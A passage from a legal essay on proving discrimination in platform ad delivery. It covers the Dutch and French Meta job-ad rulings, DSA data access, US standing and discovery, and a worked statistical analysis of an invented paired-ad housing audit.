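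Facebook's system is hard to classify as direct or indirect discrimination. If it shows a woman fewer ads for mechanic jobs because her profile says she is female, the practice is not neutral, and the French phrase "because of their gender" seems to describe direct discrimination. The California court in *Liapes* treated a similar allegation as intentional discrimination. The equality bodies may have preferred the indirect label because it was easier to prove. The audits showed an unequal result, and Meta's concession showed only that gender could be one of many inputs. The indirect label also let Meta try to justify the system, which a finding of direct discrimination would largely have ruled out.

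### How the burden of proof moves

In most lawsuits the party that makes an allegation has to prove it, and loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided. EU equality law splits this burden between the parties. Under Article 19 of the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, a claimant has to establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. Once the claimant has done so, the respondent has to prove that there was no discrimination, and loses if the judge is undecided. The directive on goods and services contains the same rule.

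Applied to the Dutch ads, the rule works like this:

1. Global Witness establishes that it advertised real jobs, that no advertiser could target them by gender, and that 97% of the people who saw one ad were women while 96% of those who saw another were men.
2. These facts suggest that the delivery system puts each sex at a disadvantage for certain jobs. The claimant doesn't have to show which part of the software caused it.
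3. Meta has to disprove the discrimination. It could use its delivery records to show that the audits were misleading, or it could justify the system.

To justify it, Meta would probably argue that people benefit from relevant ads and employers from more applicants. These aims are plausible, but Meta would also have to show that it could not reasonably achieve them with less effect on either sex. That would be difficult because by 2023 Meta had extended its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to job ads in the United States. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told Dotto it was "outrageous" that Meta had not applied its American changes globally.

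Meta responded publicly that it forbids advertisers to target job ads by gender. This helps Meta against a claim about ad targeting, but it supports the claimant in a case about ad delivery, because it rules out the advertiser's choice of audience as the cause.

Lütz lists several rulings by the EU's Court of Justice as relevant to algorithmic discrimination, and three of them suggest how courts could treat an audit. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the court held that a claimant does not need specific statistics on the people affected if she has little or no access to them. An auditor who cannot see Facebook's records is in much the same position. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant wanted to know whom the employer had hired. The court said she had no right to the information, but that a refusal to give any could count towards a presumption of discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian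 electricity company had placed its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. It could not justify this merely by saying that tampering there was common knowledge. Meta would likewise need evidence for a claim that women are not interested in mechanics' jobs.

In an American disparate impact case, by contrast, the plaintiff keeps the burden of proving causation. An American judge might let a suit continue on the same Dutch figures, but the platform could still win if the cause remained in doubt. But a US plaintiff whose suit continues can demand internal documents, while European courts usually order much less disclosure. The European presumption partly compensates for that, since a company that withholds its records may be unable to rebut it.

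Neither the Dutch nor the French decision guarantees that a court would find the presumption established. National judges decide whether the facts are strong enough, and a judge might want evidence from more occupations, larger audiences or jobs with matching qualifications.

### What Meta has to do

Neither decision is enforceable. According to Dotto, a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further, but could reach a different conclusion. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told the network that the ruling could also lead the data protection regulator to fine Meta or order changes to its algorithm. The other half of the 2023 complaints therefore matters somewhat, because a data protection authority can impose penalties that the equality bodies cannot.

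The Défenseur des droits, the French watchdog, can submit its view of the facts and the law to courts. It did so in 120 of its 268 decisions in 2025, while 100 contained recommendations, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). If somebody sued Meta in France over job ads, the watchdog could submit its finding to the court.

Meta declined to comment on the Dutch decision. It said of the French one, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." The three-month period after the French decision ended in January 2026, and it is unclear what measures, if any, Meta reported. The watchdog's press summary of its annual report, published that April, does not list the Meta decision among the year's highlights.

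Equality bodies should find it easier to get evidence in later cases. EU countries had until June 19, 2026 to apply a directive that strengthens these bodies. Lütz points out that, according to its preamble, equality bodies should have access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. A body with that access could ask Meta for the audiences of all the job ads it runs in a country instead of relying on a campaign group's sample.

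### Evidence under the Digital Services Act

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law of 2022, also requires very large platforms such as Facebook to keep a public repository of ads, which auditors can use. For each ad, the repository must show the content, the advertiser, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. The law does not require a breakdown by sex when the advertiser did not target by sex, as in a case about delivery. Meta's Ad Library does give the age and gender of the people reached by ads in the EU, so researchers can look there for skew in real job ads without buying any. In the United States, the women truck drivers could do this only for job ads that Facebook had classified as political or social.

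The repository still lacks a comparison group. It shows that an ad for mechanics reached mostly men, but not how many women were eligible and online, what rival advertisers bid, or what click rates Meta's software predicted for each group.

Under Article 40, a researcher can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed procedure has been in force since October 29, 2025. A project could in principle request the predicted action rates for men and women in job ad auctions, which no outside audit has measured. But the researcher must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, and the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. A woman suing over a missed job ad could not use this procedure to collect evidence for her own case, though she could cite the results,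 which researchers must publish free of charge.

Article 34 also requires platforms to assess their systemic risks, including risks to the right to non-discrimination, and to consider how their ad selection systems contribute to those risks. Platforms publish reports on these assessments, but the law does not require them to report how job ads are divided between men and women.

The European Commission has begun to enforce these duties, though none of the cases described here concerned skew in job ads. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over the platform's ad repository and researchers' access to data, and accepted commitments from TikTok on ad transparency (DWF, *Actualités nouvelles technologies*, 2025). In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million (DWF, 2026), after preliminary findings had criticised Temu's assessment of the risk from illegal products.

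In Europe, skew by race is much harder to study than skew by sex. Meta's library gives no racial breakdown, France does not record race in its census, and European auditors have nothing like North Carolina's voter lists. EU data protection law also restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act allows companies to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, and Lütz notes that in March 2026 the European Parliament voted to extend this permission to lower-risk systems. This could help Meta measure skew by race, but it would not give outsiders the data.

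## What audit evidence must show at each stage of a case

In the few American states whose voter records include race, outsiders can measure racial skew in a way that European auditors cannot. But courts apply a different test to that evidence at each stage of a lawsuit.

Suppose that a fair housing group in North Carolina and a team of university researchers audit a large social platform. They pick ten flats at random from current listings and, with the landlords' permission, buy an ad for each. Beside each housing ad they run a comparison ad for a weather website, with the same audience, budget and dates. Each pair has its own audience of 2,000 Black and 2,000 white voters. The platform reports viewers only by area, so the researchers infer race from location and swap the two groups' areas in half of the pairs. These are the invented totals:

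| Ads | Black users reached, of 20,000 | White users reached, of 20,000 | Black share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten housing ads | 1,400 (7%) | 2,000 (10%) | 41.2% |
| Ten comparison ads | 1,700 (8.5%) | 1,700 (8.5%) | 50% |

The housing ads reached Black users at 70% of the rate for white users. In nine of the ten pairs, the housing ad's audience had the smaller share of Black users. The group now wants to sue the platform for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act.

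### Gathering evidence under a platform's terms

The group bought ordinary ads for real flats from its own account, so it may not have broken any of the platform's rules. Auditors who invent users, as the AdFisher team did, or who collect data from web pages automatically are more likely to break such rules. They risk criminal charges, a civil suit and the loss of their accounts.

The criminal risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". The leading ruling on audits is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Two computer scientists, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to post fictitious job-seeker profiles and vacancies on hiring websites to test whether race or sex affected how the sites ranked candidates. They intended to state in every profile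 that it was fake, but the websites' terms still prohibited false information.

Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Terms of service are long, changeable and often in fine print, so they give poor warning of a criminal penalty. He also thought the government's reading would risk "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". But he noted that a breach might still have civil consequences, and he did not decide whether a researcher may continue after a website demands by letter that she stop. The researchers' lawyers acknowledge in the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* that the victory was "just one judge's opinion".

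The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act less likely. A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. Justice Barrett held that he had not violated the Act, because liability depends on whether the "gates" to a system, or to an area within it, are up or down for that person. Otherwise, she wrote, using a pseudonym on Facebook could be a crime. She also cited a brief about the danger to online civil rights testing.

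In a footnote to Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or whether contract terms can too. EFF reads the rest of the opinion as making it hard for a company to create a crime by drafting its terms cleverly. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges merely because someone had created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites in breach of their terms. The department can change that policy, and the policy does not stop a platform from suing for breach of contract.

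A platform can also end an audit without going to court. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who ran the Ad Observatory, a study of political advertising. Their browser extension recorded ads and Facebook's explanations of why a user was seeing them. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, writing that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about people who had not installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers for a year and offered them its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which they declined.

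Clark also cited Facebook's privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, replied that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had since admitted its suggestion was inaccurate. In *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts*, Alex Abdo, the Knight First Amendment Institute's litigation director, asked Facebook to write such an exception into its terms.

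Facebook's privacy concern was reasonable if the extension did collect other people's data, but it barely applies to a paired-ad audit, where the platform gives the advertiser only totals. The platform could still stop the housing group's audit by closing its account, which the group needs to buy test ads.

American researchers still lack a general legal right to audit platforms. A summary from the Office of Senator Coons (2023) described a bill to stop platforms from suing researchers who automatically collect public information while protecting people's privacy. Senators Coons and Cassidy introduced the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in December 2025, and it went to committee. Draft text from the Senate Judiciary Committee would bar suits over research that breaks a platform's terms, but a ban on lawsuits alone would not stop a platform from closing a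 researcher's account.

In early 2026, national regulators started assessing the first applications under the EU's system for access to internal data, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *EU’s platform data-access system enters crucial test phase*. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* reports that the UK is preparing its own system for 2027 at the earliest.

### Finding a plaintiff with standing

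A federal court will examine what happened to the individual plaintiff, which the audit does not show because it measured outcomes for 20,000 Black users as a group.

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a tester sue even though she had no intention of renting. A Virginia company told Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, that it had no apartments available, but told a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available homes, and the company had lied to Coleman. It had told the white tester the truth, so he could not sue on that ground.

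A user who never receives an ad has a harder case, because nobody lied to her and she may not have asked for anything. *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025) is an especially serious obstacle for the invented group, because the Fourth Circuit decided it and that court's rulings bind federal judges in North Carolina. Opiotennione, aged 55, was looking for a flat near Washington, D.C. Several property managers had targeted their Facebook ads at people aged 50 or younger, so she never saw them. She sued the companies under local laws.

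Judge Rushing, writing for a unanimous panel, held that Opiotennione lacked standing. Opiotennione had used Facebook and missed some ads, but "[m]illions of people could say the same", including many younger users in the target group. Her only search involving these companies was scrolling through her feed. She had not asked them for information, and anyone could find the flats on the buildings' websites. The court distinguished *Havens*, where the tester had asked for information, and *Vargas*, where two friends had run the same search and received different results. Her stigma claim also failed, because she had not seen the ads and did not allege that their content was discriminatory.

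The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Property Managers Not Liable for Age-Targeted Ads on Facebook* (2025) overstates the ruling, because the judges did not decide whether the age targeting was lawful.

The invented figures show why it is hard to prove from a skew that a particular person was injured. Suppose that without the skew, the ad would have reached 10% of Black users, the same rate as for white users. Of every 100 Black users, seven saw the ad, three missed it because of the skew and 90 would have missed it anyway. The chance that a Black user who did not see the ad missed it because of the skew is therefore 3 in 93, or about 3%.

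A plaintiff who was eligible for many ads has a better argument. If the same skew affected 50 housing ads, and each ad was delivered independently, the chance that she missed at least one ad because of it is about 78%. That might satisfy a court that sees the injury as a lost opportunity. The Fourth Circuit would probably also want evidence that she asked for information and that the platform withheld it.

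Another of the court's objections is weaker against a platform. The judges doubted that the age limit was why Opiotennione didn't receive the ads, partly because Facebook's algorithm determined who in the target group received them. A suit over ad delivery challenges that algorithm directly. But Opiotennione had earlier sued Facebook over financial ads, and a federal judge in California found no injury in that case either.

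The group could look for Black home-seekers who used the platform's search function, or send pairs of testers to make identical searches. Such a test would resemble *Havens* more closely than a missed ad in a feed does. The Supreme Court has not settled how far tester standing extends beyond *Havens*. It took up that question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), which concerned disability information on hotel websites, but dismissed the case as moot.

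The group might also sue in its own name. In *Havens*, a fair housing organisation could sue because it alleged that the company's racial steering had impaired its housing counselling and referral service. The Court interpreted that part of *Havens* narrowly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical associations that opposed the FDA's rules on an abortion drug had spent money on studies and public education, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning.

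A group suing an ad platform cannot count the cost of its audit as an injury. It needs evidence that the platform interfered with the group's existing work. If the group runs a counselling service, for example, its records might show that clients who relied on the platform heard about fewer suitable flats and that counsellors spent extra hours finding homes for them. A group that only campaigns and publishes research would probably fail in federal court.

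Government agencies avoid most of this difficulty, as HUD did when it opened its own complaint against Facebook. Some local laws also help, such as the D.C. consumer statute the Equal Rights Center sued under.

### Surviving the motion to dismiss

The audit becomes more useful once the group has a plaintiff with standing. The complaint only has to make the claim plausible, so the researchers do not yet have to defend their methods.

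The audit provides three of the necessary facts. It identifies a practice (the delivery of housing ads), measures a racial gap, and shows that the gap arose even though the advertiser targeted equal numbers of Black and white users. The neutral targeting also helps against a Section 230 defense, because the group can allege that the platform chose the audience itself.

The Equal Rights Center's complaint shows how lawyers can combine different kinds of evidence. It describes real ads that ProPublica found in 2019, including a job ad from a construction supplier, Dolese Bros., that was not targeted by sex but reached 20,000 people, 87% of them men. Like the truckers' Ad Library figures, these examples don't establish what caused the skew. The complaint then uses the paired education ads to connect a racial skew to Meta's algorithm.

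The lawyers also alleged that competition from other ads "cannot" explain the gaps between the paired ads. A judge can accept that for now, but the hypothetical group would do better to allege that competition cannot fully explain the gaps, a claim its expert could still defend at trial.

Whether missing an ad makes a home "unavailable" under the Fair Housing Act is a question of law that the audit does not settle. The group also needs facts that connect its ten test ads to the period when the plaintiff was looking for a flat.

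### What discovery can add

If the judge lets the case continue, each side can demand documents and data from the other. This is the first point at which the group can find out why the housing ads reached fewer Black users. The most useful records would be these:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Auction logs with competing ads, bids, predicted action rates and quality scores | Whether the housing ads lost because of the platform's predictions or because of rival bids |
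| Model inputs and training data | Whether the software used race or a close substitute |
| Clicks and enquiries on real housing ads | Whether the predictions were equally accurate for Black and white users |
| Internal experiments with other models or settings | Whether another design narrowed the gap, and what it cost |
| Fairness reviews and staff messages | What employees knew and why they kept the design |
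| Software version history | Whether the system in the audit was the one that affected the plaintiff |

With the auction logs, an expert could replay the auctions and change one input at a time. Suppose that giving Black users the same predicted action rates as white users raises the housing ads' reach among Black users from 7% to 9%, and that also matching the rival bids for the two groups raises it to 10%. On these figures, the platform's predictions account for two percentage points of the lost reach and rival bids for one. The split can depend on which input the expert changes first, so she should report the results of both orders.

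The logs could also reveal a cause that nobody had alleged. Datta and colleagues say a skew could result from a simple coding error or from outsiders manipulating the system. An outside test would record the same numbers in either case.

In *United States v. Meta*, the government was able to allege that Facebook had acknowledged using race and sex in ad delivery. No paired-ad audit could have established that Facebook used them.

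The platform will object that the logs contain trade secrets and personal data, and that producing them would cost too much. These are fair concerns, because federal rules limit discovery to what is relevant and proportionate to the case. But the group does not need the logs of every auction. It could answer most of its questions with a random sample that uses coded user numbers, produced under a court order that lets only the experts see it. Federal Rule 34 allows a party to test or sample electronic data as well as copy it.

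Some records may no longer exist. Meta, for example, told its settlement reviewer that it keeps each housing ad's full eligible audience only briefly. A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the group should send a letter listing the records it needs as soon as it plans to sue.

The platform can demand the researchers' records too. If the researchers ran four earlier pairs of ads, found no skew and left them out of the published results, the platform's lawyers will probably find out.

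### Proving the claim

At trial, the researchers would testify as experts. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as amended in December 2023, requires the party calling them to show that, more likely than not, their testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges often assess a method by asking whether researchers have tested it, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it produces errors and whether specialists generally accept it. A paired-ad audit should do well, since several teams have published studies that use the design and its rate of false positives is easy to calculate. An expert is more likely to run into trouble by claiming too much, such as concluding from an audit of ten housing ads that the platform discriminates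 against Black home-seekers across the country. The audit alone shows only that the platform delivered those ten ads differently from the comparison ads.

**Is the gap too large for chance?** The two-proportion test gives a z of about 7.3 for the difference between the two audiences' Black shares. That is far above the threshold in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a teacher-hiring case in which the Supreme Court suggested that chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of more than two or three standard deviations.

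The platform's expert could reply that the 6,800 people reached are not independent pieces of evidence, because the software may make the same error about an ad for every user. A cautious analyst would then count each pair of ads once. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least nine out of ten going in the specified direction would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%, so the result still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

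*Hazelwood* also shows that the strength of statistical evidence can depend on the comparison group. The school district had hired 405 teachers in two years, and 15 of them were Black. If the labour market included the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of qualified teachers were Black and the expected number of Black hires was about 62, more than six standard deviations above the actual number. Without the city, 5.7% were Black and the expected number was 23, less than two standard deviations above the actual number. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had not determined which comparison was right.

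The same problem could arise here. Suppose the platform's records show that only 14,000 of the Black users and 16,000 of the white users opened the app while the ads were running. The housing ads then reached 10% of those Black users and 12.5% of those white users, so the ratio rises from 70% to 80%.

The group can partly answer this objection with the comparison ads. Those ads reached equal numbers of Black and white users, so they reached available Black users at 114% of the rate for available white users. Dividing 80% by 114% gives 70% again, because the same number of users were available to both kinds of ad. The difference between the two kinds of ad is therefore as large as before, but some of it now comes from comparison ads that favoured Black users.

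The platform could also argue that the proper comparison is with people looking for a flat. Neither the voter lists nor the weather ads identify those people, so the group would need surveys or the platform's data on housing searches. The group could also argue that past searches are a poor guide if the platform had shown Black users fewer housing ads for years.

A high z does not show that a gap is large enough to matter. The federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have used the *four-fifths guideline* since 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The housing ads would fall below this threshold at 70% but not at exactly 80%.

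The guideline was written for hiring and promotion, so a court in a housing case does not have to follow it. Its result also depends on whether the expert compares the users an ad reached or the users it missed. The housing ads reached 7% of Black users and 10% of white users, but the difference sounds smaller when the same result is reported as 93% and 90% missed. The expert should report the ratio, the three-point gap and the number of people affected. If 100,000 Black users are eligible to see an ad, a three-point gap means it reaches 3,000 fewer of them than it would at the rate for white users.

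If the court accepts all this, the audit has helped prove the first step of the burden-shifting test, but the platform can still justify its system. Under EU equality law, similar figures might already have shifted the burden of proof.

### The platform's objections

The platform will probably object that ten ads with small budgets reveal little about its ordinary business. This is a good objection to a claim about how common the skew is, but it is weaker here than it would be against ads designed to expose stereotypes, because the group chose its flats at random, much as the Justice Department chose the houses in its tests of Facebook. The group's expert can best answer it by using the platform's own records to calculate the same ratio for every real housing ad in the state. If those ads show no gap, the group's case becomes much narrower. If there is a gap, the evidence for it no longer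 depends on artificial ads, and the audit helps to explain it.

A defence based on user preferences is harder to judge. The platform may say that its software correctly predicted that Black users would be less interested in these flats. Suppose that 2% of viewers in each group clicked on the housing ads. Black users would then account for only 28 clicks, and their true click rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.7%. The software also showed the ads to people it had rated as promising, so they may not be typical. The audit therefore cannot refute the defence, though the platform may have data on millions of clicks that could be used to do so.

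Even accurate predictions would leave the gap in place, so they belong mainly to the platform's justification.

Rival bids raise the causation question from *Inclusive Communities*, and courts could reasonably disagree about whether the platform is responsible for the part of the gap those bids cause. But in the invented replay, the platform's predictions reduced Black users' reach from 9% to 7% even before counting rival bids, so the group would still have a case.

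The platform may say that it has replaced the software since the audit. This matters more for an order about future conduct than for compensation for past harm. A defendant that stops a practice after being sued usually has to show that the practice is not likely to start again. A private plaintiff generally has only two years to sue under the Fair Housing Act, and academic publication can take up much of that time. A plaintiff should repeat the test before filing and again before trial.

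### Designing and monitoring a remedy

The audit gives the court a starting point and a test it can repeat. It does not identify the people who should receive damages or show which change to the software would work. A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do, so an order to "deliver housing ads fairly" would be too vague.

If an order set only a target ratio, the platform could raise the ratio from 70% to 100% by reaching 600 fewer white users, without reaching more people in the other group. A better order would also set a minimum number of people the ad must reach in each group for a given budget. The Meta settlement did not set this minimum.

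Monitoring needs larger tests than the original audit, because a smaller gap is harder to detect. A monitor needs about 500 viewers for each of the two ads to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when the ratio is 70%, and about 5,700 when the ratio is 90%.

The monitor should have access to internal records and should also buy ads, which Guidehouse did not do. Imana and colleagues note that AlgorithmWatch called in 2023 for "adversarial audits" that did not rely on Meta. The platform should not know which ads belong to the monitor, because it could treat them differently.

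### A checklist for an audit built for court

- Register a dated plan before buying the first ad. It should fix the number of pairs, the budgets, the comparison ads, the main statistical test, the smallest gap that would matter and the point at which the test ends.
- Ask a lawyer to compare the plan with the platform's terms. Use real offers and a genuine account where possible, and collect totals instead of personal data.
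- Choose ads at random from real listings, and try more than one budget.
- Look for people with standing while the audit is running. Home-seekers and testers should save their searches, the results and the dates. An organisation should record any effect on its existing services separately from the cost of the audit.
- Repeat the test in another month and another place, preferably with a second team that has not seen the first results. Imana and colleagues published their data and used only tools open to any advertiser, which makes replication easier.
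- Report every run, including pilots, failures and results that point the other way.
- Keep the original reports, receipts, images, audience lists and code somewhere the platform cannot delete them. A digital fingerprint of each file, made at the time, helps to prove later that nobody has altered it. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify copies in this way.
- Test an alternative that the platform could adopt. The group could run a third copy of each housing ad, to a separate but similar audience, and ask the platform to maximise reach instead of clicks. If those copies reached 1,650 Black users and 1,800 white users for the same money, the ratio would rise to 92% and the total audience would grow slightly, from 3,400 to 3,450. The researchers should count enquiries to the landlords as well, because the platform will argue that a wider audience produces fewer tenants.
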